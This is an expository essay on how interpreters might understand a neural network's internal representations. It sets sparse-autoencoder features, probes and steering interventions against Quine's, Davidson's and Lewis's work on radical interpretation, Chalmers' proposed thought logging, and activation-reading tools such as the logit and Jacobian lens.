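# Understanding another system's internal representations by translation or by explanation

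## Representations, translation and explanation

Understanding another system's internal representations means finding out what goes on inside a mind or machine other than one's own, such as a stranger who speaks an unknown language, an animal, or a computer program that writes text. Philosophers of language and mind have worked on this problem for decades, mostly using human beings as the example. Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a newer form of it, since they can read every number inside the machine and still not know what the numbers represent. In this section, the subject system is the mind or machine under study, and the interpreter is the person or tool trying to understand it. An interpreter can translate the subject system's inner states into the interpreter's own terms, much as a translator does with a foreign sentence, or explain from the outside how those states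 arise and what they cause.

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) imagine a case that shows why the difference between translation and explanation matters. A quantity inside a large AI model rises on a deceptive promise in a dialogue and on a deceptive cadence in music, where the harmony heads for its expected close and lands elsewhere. It also rises on an exception that changes how a legal rule reads, a late branch that changes what a computer program returns, and a picture in which the object that first catches the eye turns out to belong to the background. When researchers alter the quantity, the model's output changes in a regular way. A human can see a resemblance among these cases, since each sets up an expectation and then revises it. But if the quantity stays flat on most other surprises, such as the punchline of a joke, then "violated expectation"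 is only a rough description, and nobody has a better one.

Call this quantity D. Someone might think that we can't understand D without finding the missing phrase for it. Someone else might reply that a person already understands D if they know what activates it, how the network computes it and what it changes, even if they have no phrase for it.

### Activations, directions and interventions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each doing arithmetic on the numbers it receives from the layer before. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). It then computes a list of numbers called an activation, z = (z₁, …, zₘ), at every layer and token position, with m often in the thousands.

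An activation is a list of m numbers, which can be pictured as a point in m-dimensional space. A direction in that space is another list of m numbers, v, scaled to length one. We measure how far the activation lies along the direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For example, if m = 3, the activation (2, 1, 5) and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) give 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. If D is a direction, "D rises" means that this sum gets larger.

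Researchers look at directions because single entries of the list, the "neurons", often respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual hypothesis, superposition, which is that the network fits in more directions than it has neurons by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. To find such directions without deciding beforehand what to look for, researchers commonly use a sparse autoencoder, a second and simpler network. As *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes, it turns an activation x into a much longer list f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. It is trained to rebuild the activation accurately while leaving most of f at zero, so typically fewer than 1% of f's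 entries are active at once. Each entry of f is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec gives its direction.

The word "feature" is ambiguous. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher for AI researchers, collects passages in which the same authors use it both for something inside the network and for the property of the input which that thing detects, such as a dog's head. Philosophers call the thing inside the network a vehicle and what it represents its content. D is a vehicle that everyone can find, but nobody can put its content into words.

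Two kinds of experiment connect vehicles with contents. One is the probe, which tests for a property that the interpreter can already name. Researchers label many inputs for the property (is the subject of this sentence plural?), record the activations, and train a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations alone. They then test it on new inputs. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding explains what a successful probe shows. The information that the activations h carry about the property Z is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations minus the uncertainty afterwards. The probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If half the inputs have the property, the starting uncertainty is one bit, so an expected error of 0.2 bits means that the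 activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the property. Because a probe needs labels for a property chosen in advance, researchers would not have discovered D by probing.

In an intervention, an interpreter deliberately changes an activation and then runs the rest of the network with the changed value. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, use the standard form, which adds a multiple c of a direction ŵ to the activation h at every token position, giving h_steered = h + c·ŵ. A negative c suppresses the direction. A large enough push in any direction can damage the output, so they also push along random directions and compare the damage. An interpreter needs an experiment of this kind to learn what a direction does, rather than only what accompanies it.

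### When a state counts as a representation

People in machine learning often call any activation a "representation" of the input. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, like Harding, reserves the word for inner states that stand for something. In this stricter sense, a representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information. Each of these two conditions excludes some states that meet the other.

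The information condition concerns what the state correlates with, and on its own it is very easy to meet. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, that by this standard a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and green leaves represent past sunlight. Correlation also doesn't determine which of several things a state represents. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a darker one, and their firing correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture.

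The use condition requires that the system use the information in an activation to do its task. A probe may easily read information that the network doesn't use. Harding therefore proposes reducing the information about the property, leaving the activation otherwise unchanged, and checking whether the system does its task worse. For example, when the language model BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children … at us", it prefers "waves" to "wave". If it does so because it represents "man" as singular, removing the information about number should make it worse at choosing the verb. The test is hard to carry out cleanly because a clumsy removal could also take out the sentence's grammatical structure, which the same activation carries, and because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information. Harding addresses the second difficulty by requiring that the change make every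 plausible probe less certain.

Many philosophers add that a representation must be able to be wrong. Baker and colleagues describe a brain area that responds to faces and, they suppose for the argument, responds in just the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces. If correlation alone determines what the area represents, then it represents "face or face-like object" and never makes a mistake. The response to an outlet counts as an error only when we consider what the response is for, such as finding other people. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a list of tests for representation can leave out error, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains a system's success or failure by itself. That may be right, but error still matters once an interpreter proposes a particular content, because a content that makes every response correct adds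 nothing to a list of what triggers the responses.

D's regular effects suggest that it meets the use condition. The information condition is harder to assess, because Harding's test needs a named property and D has none. Pierucci and colleagues set a weaker requirement, that the state systematically track some regularity across a defined range of contexts and play a reproducible part in the computation. Researchers can check this without naming the regularity, by trying new promises, cadences and legal exceptions and seeing whether D rises again. A sceptic can still object that D tracks five unrelated regularities. Interventions would provide the best evidence against this objection. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) measures how comparable a feature's effects are when researchers intervene on it in different contexts. If raising D had the same specific effect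 in dialogue, music and code, that would considerably strengthen the hypothesis that D has a single content. If the effects had nothing in common, D would seem more likely to be an artefact of the tool that found it.

Even then the two conditions can point to different contents. Suppose that raising D makes the model go back and restate what it has just produced, whatever the subject. The inputs would suggest that D is about something late overturning something early, while the effects would suggest that it is an instruction to start again. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a real feature with a similar split. It is active mainly on competitive business and financial text, but amplifying it pushes the model's output towards war. Together, the inputs and effects suggest trade wars and bidding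 wars, which neither would reveal alone. Across several thousand features, the best descriptions used both inputs and outputs. Descriptions drawn from inputs better predicted what activates a feature, and those drawn from outputs better predicted what it does, often by wide margins.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a less clear-cut case in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. The texts that most strongly activate one feature suggest the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning a passage in which a chatbot reminds the user that it is only an AI. The unaltered model produced such disclaimers on 87.5% of questions about itself. When pushed along the feature's direction with a strength of c = 500, it answered like a contemplative philosopher, and at c = 1000 the disclaimers were gone. The label therefore describes when the feature is active better than it describes what the feature does. This evidence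 is limited because only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, and a push of that size, about a third of the activation's typical length on the prompts, may take the network outside its normal working range. A second model, Gemma-2-2B, made a similar switch without losing coherence.

The word "because" in the definition of a representation helps somewhat in such cases. The content is whatever regularity the state must track for the system's use of the state to make sense. An interpreter has to find one content that accounts for both the state's triggers and its effects, but for D the interpreter's vocabulary has no term for that content.

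### Translation, outside explanation and designation

A translation pairs a representation with an expression in the interpreter's own language that has the same content. A translation of D would be a phrase in English or mathematics that applies to the cadence and the legal exception but not to the joke. "Violated expectation" fails as a translation because it applies in cases where D does not activate. Philosophers have developed theories of how to interpret a stranger's language and beliefs without prior knowledge of either, and Chalmers applies those theories to AI.

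An outside explanation describes what causes a representation, how the system builds it and what effects it has, but it need not express the content. Williams and colleagues describe the general form, which is familiar from biology. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts and activities that together produce something, so people can also use it to find where to intervene if they want a different result. For D, it might trace which earlier layers feed the direction, how they combine their signals, and which later parts of the network respond. An engineer could understand every word of this explanation without knowing what D means, even if D's content can't be expressed in human terms. This possibility is easy to overlook because Chalmers's broad definition of interpreting an AI system, explaining what it does "in human-understandable terms", covers both explaining a representation and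 translating its content.

Designating a representation is more modest than translating or explaining it, because a designation only picks the representation out by a label, by coordinates or by a procedure for finding it. "Feature 26221" designates the self-disclaimer feature in Qwen, and "D" designates D. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish identifying which representation one is studying, which a designation does, from saying what distinction that representation draws in human concepts. Designations make experiments possible and let two laboratories be sure they are referring to the same thing. But people can mistake a convenient nickname for a translation, especially after months of using it.

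### Four kinds of opacity

Researchers say of many internal states that they "don't know what it means". The remark can describe four quite different situations.

Most often, nobody has examined the state yet. Kim and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders typically produce between 16,384 and 262,144 features, while studies that inspect features by hand usually look at around a hundred, or 0.6% to 0.04% of the total. Other language models label the rest, and people rarely check those labels. When researchers do examine a network, they tend to look for properties they can name. Pierucci and colleagues argue that this bias could make the inside of a network seem more familiar than it is, since a probe can find only properties for which somebody wrote labels.

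A state can also remain unlabelled after someone has examined it and found no good description. The method of description may be inadequate. Kim and colleagues have a category for features whose examples share a spelling pattern that the automatic explanations miss, and another for a missed pattern of topic or tone. Features in both categories could be described better. Other features may be hard to describe because they respond to a jumble with no pattern in it, or because they split one concept arbitrarily with a neighbouring feature. A feature that responds to a jumble may not represent anything, which would leave nothing to translate. A missing label is therefore poor evidence that a state has exotic content. Pierucci and colleagues say that a state with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary human meaning.

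A representation is untranslatable when no expression now available to the interpreter matches its content. This requires more than the lack of a single word. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue and English does not, but English speakers can still say "light blue". Untranslatability also depends on who is interpreting and when, because people coin terms and learn new distinctions. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) trains new words into a language model's vocabulary to stand for concepts. Until a human can tell when such a word applies, it only designates the concept and doesn't help them understand it. To show that a representation is untranslatable, researchers would need to find a stable pattern in its triggers and effects, and conduct a serious search in which every candidate phrase, including long and technical ones, failed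 to match that pattern in some way.

The strongest claim is that a representation is beyond understanding, meaning that the interpreter cannot translate, explain or learn it, even with time and aids. None of the weaker conditions implies this. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted directions from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, without using human labels for them. Four top grandmasters then studied example positions and got better at finding the program's moves in new ones, so people could learn something of what these unnamed directions represented.

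D, as described, is examined and unlabelled, and it may be untranslatable. If translation is the only way to understand a representation, an interpreter cannot understand an untranslatable one. If there are other ways, it remains an open question whether an interpreter can, because an outside explanation might deepen people's understanding of states they can also translate but not be enough for them to understand states they can't.

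## Interpreting a stranger from scratch

Translation is hardest when the interpreter starts with no dictionary, no bilingual helper and no related language. Philosophers have used this situation since 1960 to ask what could make one translation right and another wrong. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Donald Davidson (1974) concluded from it that nothing could show that an activity is a language if nobody could translate any of it. If something similar holds for a machine's internal states, an interpreter who fails to translate them should suspect that they have no content.

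### Quine's field linguist

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine described the situation in *Word and Object* (1960) and called it radical translation. A linguist arrives among people whose language no outsider has learned. The linguist's only evidence is what the speakers see and hear and how they behave. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

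To test the guess, the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note whether the speaker agrees. Waiting for more remarks is a weaker test. If the language has one-word sentences for "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit", a speaker who volunteers one of them at a time never reveals that another would also have been true. Asking requires knowing the words for yes and no. Quine's linguist has two candidates, "Evet" and "Yok", and repeats the speakers' own remarks back to them. The more common answer is probably "yes", since people tend to agree with what they have just said.

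This questioning can establish what Quine calls the stimulus meaning of a sentence for one speaker at one time. It consists of the set of all patterns of sensory stimulation that would prompt the speaker to assent to the sentence, and the set of all those that would prompt dissent. Quine defines it by stimulations rather than actual rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would prompt the same answer. Taken as whole sentences, "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" match if they have roughly the same stimulus meaning. The linguist can identify some logical words similarly. For example, an expression means "not" if adding it to short sentences that speakers accept makes them reject those sentences, and vice versa. Quine treats all these translations as ordinary hypotheses, which further observation can support or overturn.

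The difficulty begins when the linguist moves from sentences to terms. "Gavagai" might apply to rabbits, to rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life) or to undetached rabbit parts. Whenever a rabbit is present, a stage and a part are too, so the stimulus meaning is the same on all three translations. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part. The linguist might point at a rabbit, wait, point at it again and ask whether this is the same gavagai as before. A "yes" favours rabbits over stages only if the expression that the linguist has translated as "is the same as" does mean that. If it means "is a stage of the same animal as", the "yes" fits rabbit stages equally well.

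To write a dictionary, the linguist must cut utterances into words and pair those words with English ones. Quine calls these pairings analytical hypotheses, and he argues that they go beyond all possible evidence. Two linguists could write complete translation manuals that both fit everything the speakers would ever assent to or dissent from, but that translate countless sentences in incompatible ways. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* calls this indeterminacy of translation a sceptical conclusion, because it implies that there is no fact about which manual is correct, rather than a fact that the linguist lacks the evidence to find.

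One of the argument's two premises is that a change in the translation of one word can always be offset by changes elsewhere. The rabbit case shows how this works for a couple of expressions, but Quine admits that he has no example for a whole language, since producing one would require a second complete translation from scratch. His rival translations of "Gavagai", "there is a rabbit" and "there is a rabbit stage", are also true on the same occasions, so they don't show his stronger claim that rival manuals might give one sentence translations with opposite truth values.

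The other premise is that only dispositions to observable behaviour bear on meaning. Quine supports this by noting that people learn language from what others visibly do. Dolan (1967) objected that Quine's criteria leave out much of the information relevant to judging translation manuals, and that indeterminacy therefore doesn't follow from them. Linguists, for instance, expect a short common word to stand for a whole rabbit rather than a part of one. Quine accepts this as a practical rule but denies that it is evidence about the speakers. The rule depends on the assumption that the speakers are enough like us to have a short word for rabbits, which is reasonable for human beings but much less so for a neural network.

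An interpreter of a neural network has evidence that Quine's linguist lacks. If an activation stayed constant while one rabbit crossed a video, and changed when another rabbit took its place, that would be a reason to think the network tracks individual rabbits rather than rabbit stages. Quine considers a related suggestion, that the right translation is the one embodied in a bilingual's nerves. He answers that a second bilingual could connect the two languages differently and still speak each in the same way. This answer is convincing only if behaviour is the sole standard for a correct translation. If a representation's content also depends on how the system uses it internally, looking inside can rule out some rival translations, though perhaps not enough to leave only one.

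### Belief, meaning and charity

Davidson took up the problem in 1973 under the name radical interpretation. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he described his aim as a theory that gives the meaning of every sentence of a language and that someone who doesn't yet understand the language can verify. The interpreter therefore can't start with detailed knowledge of what the speakers believe, so Davidson lets the interpreter start with knowledge of which sentences a speaker accepts as true and in what circumstances.

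Whether someone accepts a sentence depends both on what they take it to mean and on what they believe. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The boats differ in where the smaller mast stands. Your companion may be using the word in its usual sense and have a false belief about the mast's position. But if the view is good and your companion has sharp eyes, they more likely use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You choose the translation that leaves them with sensible beliefs.

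With a complete stranger, the interpreter has to do this for all the speaker's sentences at once. Davidson's interpreter starts by assigning each sentence a truth condition that, in the interpreter's opinion, holds just when the speaker accepts the sentence. The interpreter then revises these assignments to keep the theory simple and to allow for mistakes that are easy to explain. This is the principle of charity. Davidson thinks interpreters have no choice about it, because they can't identify anything as an error until they have matched up many sentences on the assumption that the speaker is mostly right.

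This is a good reason to think an interpreter must assume something about what the speaker believes, but a weaker reason to assume that most of it is true. A person with a broken thermometer will have false beliefs about the temperature, and an interpreter who knows about the thermometer should expect them. Even with charity, the interpreter may have too little evidence. *Meaning, Truth and Interpretation* argues that Davidson's interpreter can't reach the intended goal at all with the data Davidson permits.

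### Davidson's case against an untranslatable language

Davidson's 1974 paper argues against the idea that people may have conceptual schemes, or systems of categories, so different that nobody can translate from one to another. A very quick argument against this idea is that any evidence that we can't interpret an activity is equally evidence that the activity isn't speech. Davidson thinks this is true, but he wants to derive it rather than assume it, because assuming it would simply make translatability part of the definition of a language.

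He does so by asking what else could identify an untranslatable language as a language. In his example, we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. Davidson asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. Our only grounds would be our own translation of Saturnian, and we would have reason to doubt that translation if it implied that Saturnians could translate a language we can't.

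People also say that a language "organises" the world, or that it "fits" experience. Davidson objects that organising requires several things to organise, as when a person organises a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it. To discover that a foreign language sorts things in an unfamiliar way, an interpreter must already be able to pick out the things it sorts, which takes a lot of successful translation. As for fitting, a theory that fits all possible evidence is just a true theory. An alien scheme would then be largely true but untranslatable.

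Davidson now uses a condition that the logician Alfred Tarski set for theories of truth. A satisfactory theory of truth for a language L must imply, for every sentence s of L, a statement of the form

s is true if and only if p,

where p is a translation of s into the language of the theory. An English theory of truth for German, for example, must imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson concludes that we have no understanding of truth, as it applies to a language, that is independent of translation. If so, "largely true but untranslatable" gives us no way to recognise an alien language.

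This last step is the weakest. Tarski's condition applies to theories of truth stated in a particular language, so a theory stated in English needs English sentences on its right-hand side. It doesn't follow that a sentence needs an English translation to be true. Suppose one stranger looks into a closed box and speaks, and another listens and then fetches the tool that the contents require. After a hundred boxes, an observer would have good evidence that the speaker's sentences carry accurate information, even without an English equivalent for any of them.

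Davidson could fairly reply that the observer has begun to translate, having worked out that the sentences are about what is in the boxes. But then translation has failed only partially, which Davidson allows. He accepts that one language may have predicates whose range no predicate of another language matches, and he says we can make sense of such gaps when they are local and the translation around them is generally successful. D would be a gap of this kind, because people can read most of what the model writes and can identify the promises, cadences and legal exceptions that D responds to. His argument therefore allows D to be untranslatable.

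It does show that the evidence for this can be ambiguous. If D stays flat on a joke, its content may exclude jokes, or the network may have missed the punchline. Davidson holds that no general principle forces an interpreter to attribute a difference to concepts rather than to beliefs. An interpreter can reduce the ambiguity by checking whether the network uses the punchline correctly elsewhere.

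Davidson also limits the paper's reach at the start by identifying conceptual schemes with languages, or with sets of languages that speakers can translate into one another. An activation isn't a sentence that anyone speaks. Chalmers gives the example of a mouse's map-like representation of places, which can be accurate or inaccurate without having the structure of a sentence. Extending Davidson's conclusion to such states would require a further argument that every content can be put into sentences. English speakers may also still be able to learn foreign terms that can't be translated into English as it stands. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, one of Davidson's targets, later drew this distinction between translating and learning in reply.

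### Solving for Karl

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis gives the interpreter much more to work with. He imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what every particle in his body does, his whole physical history and what he would have done in other circumstances. We then have to work out from these facts what Karl believes and desires and what his sentences mean. Lewis wants to know how the physical facts about Karl determine the facts about his mind. He uses the all-knowing interpreter to make this question vivid, not to recommend a research method.

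His answer is that the correct interpretation is the one that best satisfies six principles, which he takes from common sense:

- **Charity:** Karl believes and desires what he ought to, allowing for errors that his evidence and upbringing would explain.
- **Rationalization:** His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- **Truthfulness:** He and his usual partners in conversation try to speak truly and expect the same of one another. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl wants to avoid saying it when there is no lion.
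- **Generativity:** A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- **Manifestation:** What he is disposed to say normally reflects what he believes.
- **Triangle:** His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Davidson's method concentrates on the sentences a speaker accepts. Lewis prefers to start from all of Karl's behaviour and evidence, treating speech as one more kind of behaviour. He works out Karl's beliefs and desires first, then assigns meanings to his sentences. This order better suits a subject system that has no language of its own.

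Lewis needs more than one principle because different beliefs and desires can lead to the same choice. He spells out rationalization with decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, the sum of the values of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Karl gives rain a probability of p, staying dry in the rain is worth v to him, and the bother of carrying an umbrella subtracts c. He takes the umbrella when p × v is greater than c. The product is 4 if p = 0.8 and v = 5, and also if p = 0.4 and v = 10. So a man who is confident of rain but doesn't much mind getting wet will make the same choice as a doubtful man who hates it, whatever c is. Charity helps to decide which of the two Karl is. If he has just seen black clouds, he ought to think that rain is likely, so the first interpretation is better.

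Lewis accepts that some indeterminacy remains. He takes Quine's examples to show that the meanings of whole sentences may not settle how to divide them into meaningful parts. Sometimes no interpretation satisfies all the principles perfectly, and several compromises are equally good. But he refuses to believe that two quite different interpretations could both satisfy them perfectly. If someone proved that the known principles allowed this, he would conclude that there were more principles to find.

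Philosophers have since tried to construct such a rival. *The Nature of Representation*, a 2015 interview, describes an interpretation on which an agent believes that the universe is empty outside its "bubble", the small region it can perceive and affect. The agent's actions can still make sense on this interpretation, because the bubble contains everything the agent can see or change. *Representational scepticism* develops this "bubble puzzle" into an objection to theories like Lewis's, starting from a sketch that Lewis himself published.

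*The Nature of Representation* (2015) presents such cases as a test of the constraints, which raises the question of what to conclude when a crazy interpretation satisfies them. Lewis would look for a missing principle. The obvious candidate is a demanding version of charity, since nothing in an ordinary person's evidence suggests that the world stops at the edge of what they can see. But this relies on the interpreter's own standards for what evidence supports, and there is less reason to trust those standards when the system being interpreted learned very differently from a human.

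*Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis, 1983) corrects Lewis's earlier account in a way that matters for machines. He had tried to interpret Karl alone, but now thought that we should interpret Karl's kind. In his example, a certain hardware state of a mass-produced calculator stores a particular number in register 17. The same state may have different effects in a defective calculator, but we still say that it stores that number, because that is what it does in calculators of that model. Lewis also considered what to do if several interpretations tie for best. We could attribute to Karl only the attitudes that all of them assign or, more daringly, every attitude that any of them assigns.

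### Thought logging

Chalmers replaces Lewis's physical facts with computational ones. For a neural network, these include its structure, weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), activations, inputs, outputs and history, as well as relevant facts about its environment. The interpreter has to use these facts to work out the network's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be. Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because the concepts "kill" and "humans" might be active both in a plan to kill humans and in a rule against it. It also matters whether a system expects a disaster or is trying to cause one.

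Chalmers proposes thought logging as a long-term goal. A thought logger would take a description of a system's computation and produce a running list of its attitudes. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning the game, then a judgement, with a probability of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself. A complete log might be infinite, since a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. He therefore suggests logging only active judgements, or only those that answer a particular query. An extended log could also show the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms responsible for it.

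Lewis's thought experiment becomes a practical project with neural networks, because researchers can record nearly everything a network computes. But they lack a full theory of which computational facts give a state its content. Chalmers expects such a theory to combine the information and use conditions, and he notes that theories based on use alone often leave the content indeterminate.

Lewis described Karl's attitudes with sentences of our language or Karl's, but later admitted that this was a simplification, because both languages may lack the means to describe some of the shapes and tunes Karl has in mind. Chalmers wants a log to allow for propositions that neither language can express, and suggests inventing notation for them, even if the notation is imperfect. This is sensible, but a new symbol, like any newly coined word, only names a proposition until readers can tell when that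 proposition is true.

A paper for a 2026 conference, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, applies the old worry about indeterminacy to this project. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires satisfy every constraint on interpretation, there is no single log to recover, and what the logger prints will depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. To avoid this problem, the paper suggests either giving up the view that attitudes are whatever the best interpretation assigns or justifying constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

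In the chess example, a rival log might replace the goal of winning with the goal of reaching positions that the program's internal evaluation scores highly. In normal play the two logs predict the same moves. If researchers altered the evaluation to give lost positions high scores, and the program then headed for them, that would seem to favor the rival log. But a defender of the original could say that the program still wants to win and now has false beliefs about how to do it. To decide between the logs, researchers would need separate evidence about what the program believes. If another part of the network represented that a move would lose, and the program used that information elsewhere but made the move anyway, the original log would be much harder to defend.

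So internal evidence can distinguish between some rival interpretations that behaviour can't, which is an advantage over Quine's linguist, but it doesn't guarantee a unique log. When several interpretations survive every test, Lewis's cautious option of including only what they have in common seems best. Such a log could still help predict what the system will do, as long as the surviving interpretations agree about its most important goals.

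### Two replies to Davidson

Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that radical interpretation can fail in two ways. In one, we might apply the method properly and recognise that a system is sorting objects into categories, but find that none of our categories sorts them in the same way. They imagine an AI system that searches medical records, weather data, traffic logs and much else to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It identifies a crucial factor and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. We can see what the system picks out, but no predicate of ours, however complex, covers just those cases.

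This example is convincing as a description of what could happen, whether or not any real system has such contents. But it is a weaker objection to Davidson than it may seem, because he accepts local mismatches between predicates. Patients, birds and weather are all familiar, so they provide the shared background he requires. A stronger counterexample would need a system with hardly any content that we could match. Cappelen and Dever offer one, a map-making AI that keeps redesigning its own methods until its maps mix spatial, temporal and political relations in ways that nobody can follow.

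Radical interpretation may also not apply to the system at all. It looks for beliefs, desires, rational action or knowledge, and Cappelen and Dever think that familiar AI systems have nothing like desires and only rough analogues of beliefs. If so, charity and rationalization have nothing to apply to. Chalmers avoids this problem by defining generalized attitudes that don't require a mind, so that even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim at 70. An interpreter can look for these attitudes without deciding whether the system really believes or wants anything.

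That gets the method started but leaves it with less to work with. Rationalization narrows down Karl's attitudes because he does many different things for connected reasons, whereas a thermostat does almost nothing. The objection is therefore strongest for simple classifiers and weaker for AI agents, which choose their actions in pursuit of a goal. But an agent's beliefs and goals belong to the agent as a whole, so an interpreter could understand very well what the agent is trying to do and still not know what D, a single direction in its activations, contributes.

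### The pet rock problem

If an interpreter can't translate a state, something else must show that it has content. Cappelen and Dever illustrate the difficulty with Alex, who claims his pet rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, takes part in no conventions and has no causal connection with other users of words. Alex replies that these are human ways of meaning something and that rocks do it differently. His rock, he claims, says that it's snowing by having a cluster of quartz crystals on its upper left side.

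Alex's answer is absurd, but it has the same form as the serious claim that an AI's states get their content in a way that human theories don't cover. Cappelen and Dever say that anyone who makes such a claim must explain why the proposed facts would produce content rather than something else. They compare it with an economic recession. A recession is a slowdown in economic growth, so creatures without banks or jobs could still have one, perhaps through a change in how they barter, but it couldn't consist of them all needing haircuts. Similarly, if content consists of conditions under which something is true, the facts that give a state its content must explain why it has one truth condition rather than another. Different reactions to different situations could explain this, unlike the position of some quartz crystals.

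This test works only if the alien content still has truth conditions. For stranger cases, Cappelen and Dever ask what role content plays. They suggest that the name "Aristotle" refers to the man at the start of a long chain of uses because names serve to pass on information about distant things, and such a chain helps them do this well. Their AI example is a system that guides the global economy. The supposed contents of its outputs are probability distributions over sets of strategies for certain games. These contents would depend on games that the system simulates and on how stock markets react to its outputs. On this view, we can reasonably call them contents if they help us assess how well the system guides the economy and adjusts its own internal states for that purpose. Beliefs play a similar role when we assess a person's actions and reasoning.

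On their proposal, an interpreter can find evidence that a state plays the role of content without finding a translation, by examining the state's connections with the world and with the rest of the system. The quick argument against untranslatable languages conflates finding such evidence with finding a translation. Alex's rock fails this test because its crystals don't change with the weather and the rock doesn't use them for anything. D passes if it reliably tracks some regularity and the network uses D because of that tracking.

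Passing shows only that there is some content, and several candidates might play the role equally well. The economic example also depends on knowing what the designers wanted from the system. Relying on this knowledge is reasonable for a complete tool, but nobody designed D for a purpose, so an interpreter would have to work out D's role from how training shaped it and what it contributes to the network's performance.

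The proposal is least convincing for systems with no counterpart to action or to the handling of evidence. Cappelen and Dever suggest that we could then ask what roles action and rational assessment themselves play, and look for something else that plays those roles. They see no limit in principle to how often we could repeat this. But each step broadens the notion of content, and if the notion becomes broad enough, Alex's rock will again count as having content. The interpreter therefore has to keep some requirement that rocks fail. For example, a state might have to help the system succeed at something when the state is accurate, and make the system liable to fail when it is not. If nothing in a system meets even this requirement, it is reasonable to conclude that the system has no content to translate, and that we can only explain how it works.

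## Turning a model's activations into words

Someone interpreting a language model has one advantage over Quine's linguist, because the model already turns its own activations into human language. The last step in producing each token converts an activation into a choice among words. In 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published two methods that do something similar with activations from the middle of the computation. The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of single tokens, and a natural language autoencoder produces a few short paragraphs.

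### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

At each token position, every layer of a standard language model adds its results to a running activation called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales this activation (a step called normalization) and multiplies it by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix W_U. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

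The logit lens applies that last step early. It takes the activation h_ℓ at a middle layer ℓ and computes

softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

as though the remaining layers had nothing to add. *J-Space* (2026), an introductory article, tries this on a small open model from Google with the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower layers yield "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" turn up only after layer 26 of 34, and "eight" at layer 29.

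The early results are poor because the layers don't all use the same directions for the same things. A direction that stands for spiders at layer 15 need not be the one that makes the final step produce "spider". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this by calculating how a small change at layer ℓ carries through to the end of the network. For each layer they compute

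J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The derivative is a table of numbers called a Jacobian. It gives the change in every entry of the final activation per unit of a tiny change in each entry of the earlier one. E is the average over all such pairs of positions and over a thousand samples of ordinary text. To read an activation, they compute

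lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

and list the tokens with the highest scores. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, this is the logit lens again. On the spider text, the Jacobian lens (or J-lens) finds "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first at layers 22 to 24.

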